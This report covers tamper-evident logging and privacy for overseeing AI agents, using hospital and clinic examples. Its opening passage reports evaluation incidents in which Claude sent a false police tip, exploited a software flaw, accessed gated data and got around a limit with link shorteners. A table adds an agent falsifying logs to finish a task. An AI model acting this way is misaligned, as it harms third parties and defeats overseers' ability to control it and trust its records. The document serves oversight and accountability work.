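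Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it. The police had also missed it, because the notification had gone to spam. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic published the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around a limit. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and notified the government agencies involved. It switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

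A better log would have made no difference to the 72 days. A rule that stopped the model before it submitted any form on a real website would have prevented the tip, and with an alert on such submissions, someone could have noticed it the same night. Without either, the company needed a person or a program to review the transcripts soon after each test. An organisation that relies on later review should also log who or what searched the records, when, for what, and which records the search covered.

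The last item mattered in an earlier case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for tests in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search found three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January.

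Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per transcript, one person working full time would have needed more than 75 years to do the second pass. An AI reviewer is the only realistic choice at that scale, but the log should record that a model searched the transcripts for a particular kind of incident. An entry that said only "reviewed" would suggest that a person had read them and had also looked for false police tips.

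## How can a log be protected against tampering and omission?

The hospital held the log of the consultant's letter for six months before the investigator asked for it. The investigator needs a reason to believe that nobody changed or removed entries in that time, because several parties could gain from a false record.

| Who | Why the log might end up false | What they can usually change |
|---|---|---|
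| Overseer | To make a skipped review look careful | Their own notes, but not the audit log |
| Deployer | To win or avoid a lawsuit | The whole log, through an administrator |
| Vendor | To hide a fault in its product | The software that writes the log, and any copies it hosts |
| Intruder | To hide a break-in or blame someone else | Whatever the stolen account can reach |
| AI agent | By accident, through misleading instructions, or because a false log helps it complete a task | Any file its permissions cover |

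*A New Approach to Secure Logging* notes that experienced intruders often attack the logging system first. For an investigation of oversight, the deployer is a harder problem. A hospital's audit log can be good evidence of what a consultant did, because the consultant usually can't edit it, but it is weaker evidence when the hospital relies on it in its own defence, because the hospital can.

### Late notes in malpractice cases

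Patients' lawyers already use ordinary audit logs to look for altered records. A clinical note displays a time that its writer may be able to change, but the log records the system's own time for every edit. Suppose the consultant added "drug names checked" to the visit note after the patient fell ill and backdated the addition to the day of the clinic. The log would still show that the edit was made six months later.

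*Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes several American cases in which patients asked for such logs. In *Vargas v. Lee*, a man had surgery in 2012 to correct a clubfoot, developed gangrene and needed an amputation. His side wanted the audit trail to check that the hospital's records were complete and unaltered. The hospital produced the records but objected to supplying the trail, and the court ordered it to do so for the period just after the surgery. The man won the case, though it is unclear how much the audit trail contributed.

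In *Miller v. Sauberman*, same-day entries in a patient's record conflicted on whether he had pressure ulcers. The court held that he was entitled to know whether the record had been altered, when, and by whom. It ordered production of the data despite the defendant's cost estimate of $250,000. The records system was outdated, and the hospital needed another company's help to generate the log. A log can therefore be slow and expensive to obtain even when it exists in principle.

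The request in *Baker v. Geisinger* covered access or changes by anyone, for any purpose, including after the patient's discharge. A request that broad can identify clinicians the notes don't mention and cover the period when someone might be tempted to alter the notes to make them look better.

These logs can show when someone made a late change, but not why. A doctor who writes a note hours after an emergency may have been busy treating the patient or working out how to describe a mistake. Hospitals can reduce the ambiguity by setting a deadline for additions, such as 24 hours for inpatients.

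The larger weakness is that the defendant keeps the log. When a patient sues a hospital, a court can order the hospital to hand over its audit log, but if an administrator has already changed it, the patient may have no other copy to compare it with.

### Storage that the agent cannot write to

The simplest defence is to keep the log away from whoever it describes. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four widely used open-source agents and tampered with the log files of three. The tests mostly used the recommended default settings, so a careful administrator might protect the logs better, but many users keep the defaults.

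They recommend that only the runtime, the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, be able to write to the log. The agent would have no permission to open the file. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has also called for logs that agents cannot tamper with.

An append-only file adds a second barrier. The operating system allows new entries at the end but blocks changes to existing ones, even if the runtime develops a fault. But an administrator with full rights can turn this setting off, edit the file and turn the setting back on. Some organisations buy write-once storage devices instead. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that such a device is secure only if it works correctly, which an outsider has to take on trust.

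Sending each entry to a second computer also helps protect the log, especially if another organisation runs that computer. If the second computer is unavailable, the entries wait on the first one, where an intruder can still reach them.

### Hash chains

The fingerprints that tied the nurse's approval to the agent's action can also tie log entries to each other. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

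h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the consultant had the draft on screen for three seconds before signing. An administrator later changes the signing time from 16:50:03 to 16:54:03, which increases the recorded viewing time to just over four minutes. The fingerprints in this example are invented and shortened.

| i | Entry | Original h(i) | h(i) recalculated after the change |
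|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16:50:00, draft displayed | 3fa2 | 3fa2 |
| 2 | 16:50:03, consultant signs (changed to 16:54:03) | b81c | 5e90 |
| 3 | 16:55:00, system sends letter | 07de | c4d3 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain gets 5e90 for the second entry instead of the stored b81c. If the administrator replaces b81c with 5e90, the mismatch moves to the third entry, because the third entry's fingerprint depends on the second's. Removing an entry from the middle or swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

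The administrator can still hide the change by also replacing 07de with c4d3, which makes the chain consistent again. The calculation needs no secret, and a laptop could redo a million entries in seconds. A copy of 07de that someone else saved before the change would expose the tampering, because there is no practical way to produce a false log with the same final fingerprint.

A chain also gives no warning if someone deletes its end. Without the third entry, the first two still form a perfectly valid chain.

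### Keys that no longer exist

A log is harder to forge if each fingerprint is a message authentication code (MAC), which only someone with the secret key can calculate. But the logging computer needs the key to write new entries, so an intruder who takes over the computer will find it there.

Bellare and Yee proposed a way round this in 1997 and developed the theory in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001). The computer keeps replacing its key and erases the old one. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, used the same idea with a hash chain. Their scheme works roughly like this:

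1. The logging computer and a trusted server agree on a first key.
2. For each entry, the computer calculates the chain fingerprint and then a MAC of that fingerprint, using the current key.
3. It puts the current key through a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The result is the next key, and the computer erases the old one.
4. When the log closes, the computer writes a final entry and erases the last key.
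5. To check the log, the server starts from the first key, works out the later ones and tests the MACs.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 is written finds the key for entry 501. They can forge entries from 501 on, but they can't produce a valid MAC for a changed entry 500 because its key no longer exists. This protection of earlier entries is called forward integrity. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the intruder can't read the earlier entries either.

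Anyone who has the first key can work out all the others. If the hospital runs the trusted server as well as the logging computer, it can rewrite the whole log and give every entry a valid MAC. Forward integrity would then protect against intruders but not against the hospital itself, so an outside body would have to hold the first key to protect the patient.

Ma and Tsudik identify two further weaknesses. An intruder can delete the most recent entries, including those that record the break-in, and the server can't detect this unless it knows how many entries to expect. Someone who checks a log before the server has a full copy may also test only the last MAC, which the intruder can forge. The server can find the intruder's changes later by testing every MAC separately.

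Their own scheme combines the codes for all entries into one running value and erases the previous value after each update. The intruder can't recover the value for a shorter log, so a log with its end missing fails the test. But an investigator who wants to check one entry has to check all of them, unless the system also stores a separate code for each entry and guards against misuse of those codes.

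### One entry out of a million

With a hash chain, an investigator checking the consultant's signature against tonight's fingerprint needs every entry written in between, most of them about other patients. A Merkle tree avoids this. It combines the fingerprints of entries in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until only one fingerprint, the root, remains.

In a log of eight entries, the hospital can prove that entry 3 belongs to the log by supplying three fingerprints:

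1. The investigator calculates the fingerprint of entry 3 and combines it with the fingerprint of entry 4.
2. The investigator combines the result with the joint fingerprint of entries 1 and 2.
3. The investigator combines that with the joint fingerprint of entries 5 to 8, and compares the result with the root.

If the consultant's entry has changed by one character, the result will not match. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof. A million is slightly less than 2^20, so the proof for a log of a million entries contains about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The investigator sees none of the other patients' entries.

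A similar proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. Crosby and Wallach designed their system for auditors who keep demanding both kinds of proof from a logger they don't trust. These checks are essential because tampering goes undetected if nobody checks the log. Their prototype handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second in 2009, so speed has not been a serious obstacle for a long time.

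A Merkle tree has the same weakness as a plain hash chain. If the hospital holds the only copy of the root, it can change an entry and build a new tree.

### Witnesses outside the hospital

The remedy is to give the latest root to outside parties, often enough that little can be altered between one delivery and the next. The hospital could send it every night to a regulator and to its malpractice insurer. The root is 32 bytes long and contains no readable patient data. When the investigator arrives, the hospital has to produce a log that matches the roots the regulator and insurer already have.

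In the consultant's case, publishing the root nightly would have been enough, because the hospital had no reason to falsify the signing time until the patient fell ill, and by then its witnesses would have had the root covering that entry. Nightly publication would not stop a consultant who realised the mistake the same evening and persuaded an administrator to change the log before midnight. Hourly publication would leave less time for such a change.

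The web already uses this approach on a large scale. Browsers trust a website because an organisation called a certificate authority has vouched for it with a digital certificate. If an authority wrongly issues a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal, the bank may never find out. Certificate Transparency therefore puts certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it did not request. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes the aim as letting anyone audit both the authorities and the logs.

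Each certificate log issues a signed timestamp as a promise to include the certificate. As Laurie explains in *Certificate Transparency* (2013), anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and failure to supply it is evidence that the log is misbehaving. A hospital could do the same by attaching to each letter a signed receipt for the consultant's approval. If the approval later disappeared from the log, the family doctor's practice would have evidence against the hospital.

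Witnesses also help detect whether the hospital is keeping two conflicting logs. It could show its own safety team a log in which the consultant had the draft open for three seconds, and show the patient's lawyer one in which it was open for four minutes. Each log would pass every internal check. Laurie points out that comparing the roots exposes the split. But the people who received the roots have to compare them, so the hospital's witnesses need a way to exchange roots without going through the hospital.

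### Missing entries and false entries

All these methods protect what the software wrote, but they can't correct false entries or recover events that never reached the log. Some also can't detect on their own when entries are missing from the end.

| Gap | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Entry false when written | An agent reports a text message it never sent | Compare with the messaging company's record |
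| Event never logged | A consultant signs in a phone app that has no logging | Number the drafts before review; compare with letters received |
| Missing end | An intruder deletes the last hour | Regular heartbeat entries; a final entry when the log closes |
| Two versions | The regulator and the patient's lawyer receive different logs | Witnesses compare roots |

Sequence numbers work best if something other than the log assigns them. Suppose a hospital's AI scribe numbers its drafts, and the log covers drafts 4,811 and 4,813 but not 4,812. An investigator would know which draft to ask about. If the log assigned the numbers, a draft that bypassed it would leave no gap in the sequence.

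A heartbeat is a routine entry that records only that logging is still on. With one every minute, even a quiet hour contains 60 entries, so an hour with none means that logging stopped or someone removed the entries. If the log has forward integrity, an intruder who deletes the latest entries can't replace them with forged heartbeats, because the old keys no longer exist. The hospital could still lose, without noticing, any entries made since the last heartbeat it received.

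Ma and Tsudik object that writing all log entries at a fixed rate wastes capacity, since real events are unevenly spaced. Adding regular heartbeat entries to the ordinary ones is a compromise that uses less capacity. One heartbeat a minute makes about 526,000 a year, which would take up less than 300 megabytes at 512 bytes each.

Reconciliation means comparing the log with records that someone else keeps. In the clinic that moved 38 appointments, the messaging company might have billed for 39 texts. That would suggest the agent sent a text without logging it, although a resent message could also explain the difference. The method is strongest when the other party has no reason to help the hospital and keeps records for its own purposes. It fails for events that no other organisation records, such as the consultant reading the screen.

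Digital signatures offer only limited protection against false entries. *Authorization Architectures* distinguishes proof that the holder of a key signed something from proof that a person understood and intended the result. Cryptography can reliably provide only the first, so even when a signature is valid, the signer may have borrowed the key or not read what they signed.

No cryptographic method can guarantee that log entries are trustworthy if they were written after an intruder took control of the logging computer. An investigator who learns that a break-in took place in March should rely on the February entries and look for independent confirmation of later ones.

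### Two systems built for AI agents

Two working systems from 2026 apply these methods to AI agents. The first, *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with eight parts: the action the agent proposed, the safety rules applied to it, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the material the agent had used, the software versions, and any other agent that had requested the work. The approval part includes who approved, when, and the prompt they saw. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and some providers may forbid logging it.

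The entries form a hash chain. Each batch of 100 entries also goes into a Merkle tree, and the recorder combines the tree's root with the previous one, so a missing batch breaks the sequence. It publishes the result on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and check. The recorder encrypts the details of each event separately, so an auditor can receive the keys to a few events without seeing the rest.

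Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for a plain log. For the 200 tool calls at the clinic, that is about a hundredth of a second in total. Preparing to publish a batch took around 30 milliseconds, but a deployed system could do that in the background. Each event took 512 bytes instead of 272.

They also altered, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone detected the edits and deletions at every position except the final entry. Adding the Merkle trees caught them all. Only the version with published fingerprints detected a second, conflicting log. However, the simulated forger seems not to have recalculated the later fingerprints. A forger who did could have fooled the chain and the trees unless someone had kept an original copy elsewhere.

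The tests used mostly artificial data. The five real agent runs contained only 38 events, none of them a human approval, so the records that matter most for oversight haven't been tested realistically. The recorder also can't record actions that bypass it. An operator could delay publishing a fingerprint to gain more time to alter the log, so someone has to check that fingerprints are published on schedule. If the hospital loses the log, the published fingerprint proves that it existed but can't be used to recover its contents.

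People increasingly run agents on their own computers, where no company keeps a central log. Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that these users are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what their agents do. In Zhang's system, PunkGo, only a small trusted program, the kernel, can write to the log. Agents report their actions to the kernel, which stores the entries in a Merkle tree.

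The user can set rules that require approval for certain actions. The kernel logs the request and then the user's answer, and treats silence after a time limit as a refusal. This prevents an agent from going ahead because a nurse was too busy to respond. A refused request also uses part of the agent's activity budget, which discourages it from flooding the user with requests.

Recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the system handled about 400 actions a second, which is more than enough for one person's agents. Proving that an entry belonged to a log of 10,000 entries required 14 fingerprints, or 448 bytes. Producing that proof took 19 milliseconds because the software loaded every fingerprint first. Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical for the same reason. A better implementation could fix this.

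More importantly for oversight, the kernel records what an agent reports doing without checking whether it happened. By default, it also logs nothing when an agent tries to exceed its permissions. In one test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of which exceeded the agent's permissions, and the log contained only the other 15. Zhang calls this a deliberate trade-off and suggests logging refusals as an option. An investigator would want that option switched on, since repeated attempts may be the first sign that something is wrong.

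The third limit is that anyone with full control of the computer can stop the kernel, edit the storage and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer, the user has that control and is also the overseer. Zhang's design therefore protects users well against their agents, but it gives outsiders little protection against users who want to look more careful than they were. Zhang's software can export signed roots, and sending them to an outside witness would close much of this gap. A hospital that adopted the system would also need to send its roots to an outside witness, because its administrators have the same powers.

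As a further step, both papers suggest that the recorder could in future run in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An administrator would then find it harder to replace the recorder with a version that produces a false log.

### Do health records need a blockchain?

Blockchains can be used for health records in two ways. One is to store the records themselves on the blockchain, which would spread copies of medical data over many computers and make it very hard to delete anything. The other is to keep the records in the hospital and publish only their fingerprints on the blockchain. The blockchain is then just another outside witness, which the hospital can compare with cheaper ones.

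Bindschaedler and colleagues make the best case for using a public blockchain. A hospital, an AI vendor and a patient may never have agreed on a witness they all trust, but anyone can check a fingerprint on the blockchain, and it remains there even if the hospital closes. The researchers expect this to help most in disputes between organisations whose agents assign work to each other.

They also concede that many organisations don't need a blockchain. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough. If the parties have agreed on an auditor, it may be cheaper and simpler to use a public log like those for web certificates, or a timestamping service that signs each fingerprint with the time. Zhang rejects blockchains for personal computers because a single user doesn't need to get a group of distrustful organisations to agree.

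Cost is a weak argument for or against publishing a log's fingerprints on a public blockchain. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, publishing one fingerprint costs about $6.89 on the main Ethereum network and a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. A hospital that published one every night would pay about $2,500 a year on the main network and less than a dollar a year on the cheaper one.

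The practical burdens are a better reason to hesitate. The hospital has to protect the key that authorises publication, and outsiders need to know which blockchain account belongs to the hospital. The hospital must still store the log and be willing to disclose it. A blockchain also preserves false entries along with true ones, and it cannot reveal an approval that nobody logged.

Most hospitals already deal with regulators, insurers and auditors that could each store a few bytes a night. If the hospital had to send the root to two of them, and they had to compare what they received, it could not quietly rewrite an old approval unless both helped. For the consultant's letter, this looks like a better choice than a blockchain, but Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test a blockchain against these simpler witnesses, so their results do not show which would work more reliably in practice.

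## What does logging cost in privacy, and how can that be reduced?

A log detailed enough to reconstruct the consultant's review would contain the patient's illness, much of what the patient said in the room, and the number of seconds the consultant spent on each page. If the log is kept in tamper-evident storage, so that nobody can quietly alter it, the hospital also can't easily remove a patient's data from it.

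### Whose privacy is at stake

| Person | What the log may hold | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or user | Recordings, transcripts, prompts, drafts | A leak or a lawsuit exposes an illness or a private conversation |
| Someone the patient mentions | A brother's drinking, a former partner's address | The person never used the system and doesn't know the log exists |
| Overseer | Opening times, time on screen, edits, errors caught and missed | A manager uses the figures to set quotas or discipline staff |

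One medical consultation can leave several copies of the same facts. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) lists audio files, transcripts, summaries, draft notes and system logs, each of which raises its own questions about who may see it and for how long. Logs from AI agents expose more bystanders. If an agent that books appointments searches an inbox for one referral letter, its log may contain messages from everyone else who wrote to the clinic.

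Unlike patients, who mostly need protection from outsiders, overseers need protection from their own employer. Cigna's scorecards reportedly tracked how fast its doctors worked. A hospital that records time on screen to find reviewers who rush could later use the same data to pressure careful reviewers to work faster.

### What data protection law allows

In the European Union, the main limits on logging personal data come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016). IDPC's *Data Protection Principles*, a page by Malta's regulator, reproduces the GDPR's data minimisation rule, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. This usually favours storing less, but a log of approvals without the approved drafts might not be adequate for checking oversight.

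Purpose limitation means an organisation must specify why it collects data and may not use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. A hospital that records reading times to check its oversight of AI would struggle to justify using them to calculate bonuses. Storage limitation means an organisation may not keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires.

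The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which complicates keeping a log of AI mistakes. If an AI scribe's draft includes a false diagnosis of diabetes and the consultant deletes it, the original draft is useful evidence of a review, but it also contains a false statement about the patient. The hospital should label it as a rejected draft and keep it out of the chart, where another doctor might believe it.

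Keeping no logs also carries risk, because the accountability principle requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it follows these rules. A hospital that relies on human review to keep AI errors out of patients' records, for example, would need some evidence that the reviews happen.

Regulators give more concrete advice on how long to keep logs:

| Source | Logs covered | Period |
|---|---|---|
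| EU AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems | At least six months |
| French regulator | Logs of activity in systems that process personal data | Six months to a year in most cases |
| Swiss regulator | Logs of the processing that the Swiss rule covers | At least one year |

The French regulator, CNIL (2021), chose its range as a compromise. It considers up to a year long enough in most cases to identify security breaches, and warns that a larger store of logs could attract attackers or tempt someone to use it for other purposes. According to Mondaq, newer CNIL guidance on monitoring employees' web traffic keeps the same range and asks for a specific justification for anything longer. A hospital could have one, since a patient may take years to discover that a wrong letter caused an illness, but it would justify keeping only the records needed to investigate the letter.

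The Swiss rule, as the FDPIC sets it out, also requires that the logs identify the person who processed the data and that only those responsible for data protection or security see them, and only for that work. On a plain reading, a Swiss hospital couldn't reuse these logs to check whether its consultants read AI drafts, and would need a separate oversight log with its own stated purpose.

Rules on monitoring workers vary by country because Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU member states add more specific protections through laws or collective agreements. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Article 12 also requires employers to explain concisely how they use personal data. A hospital should therefore tell consultants that it records display times and sometimes seeds errors in drafts, though it can do so without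 saying which drafts contain them.

### A log that did not name its reviewers

The company in *Engaged AI Governance* sells software that supports training and work in industrial settings. Two developers spent about 32 hours installing an open-source tracing tool on the company's own cloud system. The company traced its AI workflows by client organisation, so if an employee at a client's factory accepted a wrong instruction, the team could find the instruction and the factory, but not the employee.

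The study counts this as a gap because the AI Act requires some high-risk systems to identify the people who verify results. The company's products are not high-risk, so the rule did not apply to them, but the company wanted to prepare for stricter requirements. To close the gap, it would have to change its login and logging systems, which the study warns could conflict with data privacy.

The study does not explain the conflict, but one could arise if names were added. A software supplier would then have a timed record of what workers at other companies asked the AI, what they accepted and how quickly. The supplier doesn't need such a record to fix bugs, and the workers' own employer could ask for it.

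One solution is for each client to give its reviewers random codes and keep the list that links codes to names. The supplier's log would contain only the codes. It could still show that the same reviewer had approved 300 instructions in an hour, and an investigator could ask the client for the name. But if the client lost or deleted the list, the investigator could no longer identify the reviewers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, so the client would have to keep the list for as long as the supplier keeps the log.

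### How staff respond to being measured

Hospital researchers have mostly used audit logs to measure clinicians, without testing how clinicians react to being measured. Shi and DiFranzo cite some evidence from other workplaces, where Chappidi and colleagues (2025) showed that record-keeping for accountability can change how an organisation works, create concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance.

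The software company's staff were more positive about logging. In a workshop, eight of them ranked legal requirements by impact and effort. They rated logging as high-impact because it would help them fix errors, and gave low ratings to formal risk management and technical documentation, which they thought mainly served auditors. Seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources.

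Overseers may likewise accept a log more readily if it helps them. A consultant might welcome a record showing that 60 drafts arrived in half an hour, because it supports a request for more staff. But the workshop participants were developers discussing an AI system's log, which did not record how fast they worked. A consultant whose reading times go to a manager may be less enthusiastic than they were.

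Resistance can also make the evidence less reliable, since clinicians who worry about short display times may leave drafts open to lengthen them. A hospital can reduce the pressure by reporting results for whole departments. This loses little information, because an individual's score on a few seeded errors is mostly chance.

### Why lawyers want less and auditors want more

In the United States, fear of lawsuits seems to influence how long hospitals keep AI transcripts of patient visits more than privacy does. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold* (2025), a patient group's summary of an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that most and perhaps all American institutions delete the transcripts once the clinician has finalised the note. The estimate comes from conversations among colleagues and in research and legal networks, because hospitals have not been publishing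 their policies. The main concern is malpractice liability, and the transcript is deleted before a lawyer would typically file a case.

Two lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, which advises health systems, give a more moderate version of this advice. James Flynn warns that keeping too much also creates legal risk in litigation, and that "excess AI artifacts" make the clinical record less clear. Alaap Shah would put content a clinician has reviewed in the medical record, apply a retention policy to drafts, and keep system logs in separate technical files so that the organisation can show it managed the risk responsibly. For the consultant's letter, the outcome would depend on how long the policy kept drafts.

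Auditors, by contrast, need to know where information came from, which permissions and policy versions applied, and what people decided, according to Shi and DiFranzo. A full trace may expose sensitive data, but a summary may leave out the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving different readers separate views of the same record. Patient 23 could then see the change to their own appointment and who was responsible for it, and an auditor could see the whole approval without the other patients' medical notes.

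The lawyers' argument is strongest for material that adds nothing to the evidence, such as a tenth copy of the same transcript, and weaker for the only recording of a disputed conversation. That recording could embarrass the hospital, but it could also clear the consultant by showing that they named the right drug and the scribe wrote down the wrong one. Privacy and liability also lead to different deletion dates, because a hospital that cared only about privacy would have no reason to delete the transcript before the patient had a fair chance to complain.

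Patients may have little say over an AI scribe's recordings of them. Under HIPAA, they can obtain records that providers use to make decisions about them, but not drafts. McDermott's *All About AI Scribes* says a scribe's recording or transcript may count as either, depending on how the clinic uses it. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes a case in which a clinic argued that its recordings were purely administrative, and the court agreed. The association had filed a brief supporting the clinic. A patient can therefore bear the privacy risk of a recording without being able to use it as evidence.

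### When a court wanted the chats

A court may want an organisation's stored logs for a purpose that neither the organisation nor its users expected. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for using news articles to build AI, and other publishers later joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how the system used their work.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would. She then ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang 2025).

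In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), said that the company normally removes deleted chats within 30 days and that the order conflicted with its promises to users. The order applied to the free service and most individual subscriptions, but not to the versions for large companies and universities. It also did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers.

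In June, District Judge Sidney Stein declined to overturn the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The two sides later agreed to end the duty as of 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also required OpenAI to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains, wherever those accounts were located. Lightcap said in October that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the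 saved data and that nobody outside the company would receive it at that time.

The publishers did obtain other chats. OpenAI had tens of billions in its ordinary logs and had offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, but it then proposed to hand over only the chats in that sample that a search linked to the publishers' work. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) called the full sample "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a US district court. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Stein upheld the order for all 20 million on 5 January 2026. He considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order sufficient safeguards. Chats that did not reproduce an article were also relevant, because they could support OpenAI's fair use defence.

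Ten days later, Wang called OpenAI's redaction of the chats "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo it and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*, 2026). In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

Both sides have since used the logs in their arguments. In July 2026, the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had hidden and destroyed evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In October, OpenAI cited its own expert, who found only 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). As of 2 November, the court had not ruled on whether it could decide the case without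 a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

A patient's lawyer, an insurer or a consultant suing over a dismissal could make similar demands for a hospital's oversight log. The hospital can promise to delete entries after a year, but a court can suspend the deletion. In the meantime, access rules limit who reads the data but can't guarantee that it stays inside the hospital. If an organisation never stores the content, neither a court nor an investigator can obtain it.

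### Storing content only for some cases

A hospital can reduce the amount of sensitive text it logs by keeping metadata (who opened, changed and signed which draft, and when) for every letter, but the full content of only some. Under CNIL's guidance on web traffic, as Mondaq describes it, employers likewise should not keep the content of a request unless they detect something malicious in it.

Suppose a hospital sends 40,000 AI-drafted letters a year and keeps the drafts and sources for a random 5%, or 2,000 letters. If 5% of those contain errors, the hospital can estimate the overall error rate to within about one percentage point, so the sample is large enough to audit the system. But the sample has a 95% chance of missing the consultant's letter. The investigator would then know when the consultant opened and signed the draft, but might never learn whether the wrong drug name was already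 in it.

The hospital could also keep the content of every letter in a risky category, such as those that start or change a medicine. The category has to be broad, because a rule that kept only drafts the software flagged as suspicious would have missed the consultant's letter. A real drug name in an ordinary sentence looks normal. Software should select the random sample before the review starts, without telling the consultant. Otherwise, people could handle the sampled letters more carefully or leave out the embarrassing ones.

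A log can leave out some personal data with almost no loss of evidence. The hospital has to keep the signed letter in the patient's record anyway, so the log can store only the differences between the draft and the signed version. Software can rebuild the draft from the signed letter and those differences. If the consultant changed nothing, the log only needs to record that the texts were identical. The method fails if someone later edits the signed letter without keeping the original, and it doesn't preserve the layout of the screen.

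### Fingerprints that nobody can guess

For the letters whose content it doesn't keep, the hospital could store a fingerprint of each draft. An ordinary fingerprint protects long, unusual texts well, but someone can discover a short or predictable text by fingerprinting all the likely possibilities and looking for a match.

In the clinic's approval records, for example, each fingerprint covers a patient, an old slot, a new slot and a standard text message. A year with 250 working days and 16 half-hour slots a day has 4,000 slots, so a patient's appointment could move in about 16 million ways. A laptop that calculates a million fingerprints a second could try them all in 16 seconds. Anyone who had the log and knew the patient's name and clinic could learn both appointment times. Identity numbers are no safer, because the same laptop could try all billion possible values of a nine-digit number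 in about 17 minutes.

A keyed fingerprint prevents this by mixing a long secret key into the calculation. Without the key, someone who guesses the text correctly can't confirm it. The hospital should use a different key for each entry. If it used a single key, identical texts would have identical fingerprints, so an outsider could see which patients had received the same message. An investigator who obtained the key for one entry could also test guesses about all the others.

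This could solve the consultant's case without a stored draft. The investigator would use the key to calculate the signed letter's fingerprint and compare it with the fingerprint of the draft that the software displayed. If they matched, the draft already contained the wrong drug name and the consultant changed nothing. If they didn't match, the investigator could replace the wrong name with the right one and compare the fingerprints again. A match this time would show that the draft was correct and that someone had introduced the error before signing.

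The approach fails if the consultant also rewrote three sentences, because nobody could guess the original wording. The investigator would then know that the draft and the letter differed, but not how. The hospital also has to keep the key, because the fingerprint is useless as evidence without it. And since the hospital can link the fingerprint to a patient, it should still treat the fingerprint as personal data.

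### Separate custody and a record of who looked

Privacy depends as much on who holds the log as on what it contains. CNIL suggests storing logs on separate equipment, where the main software can add entries but not overwrite them, and granting access only where strictly necessary. A hospital could go further by dividing the log. Its patient safety team might hold the drafts, while a data protection officer held the list linking reviewers' codes to their names. The consultant's manager could see the department's overall results, but not the drafts or the list.

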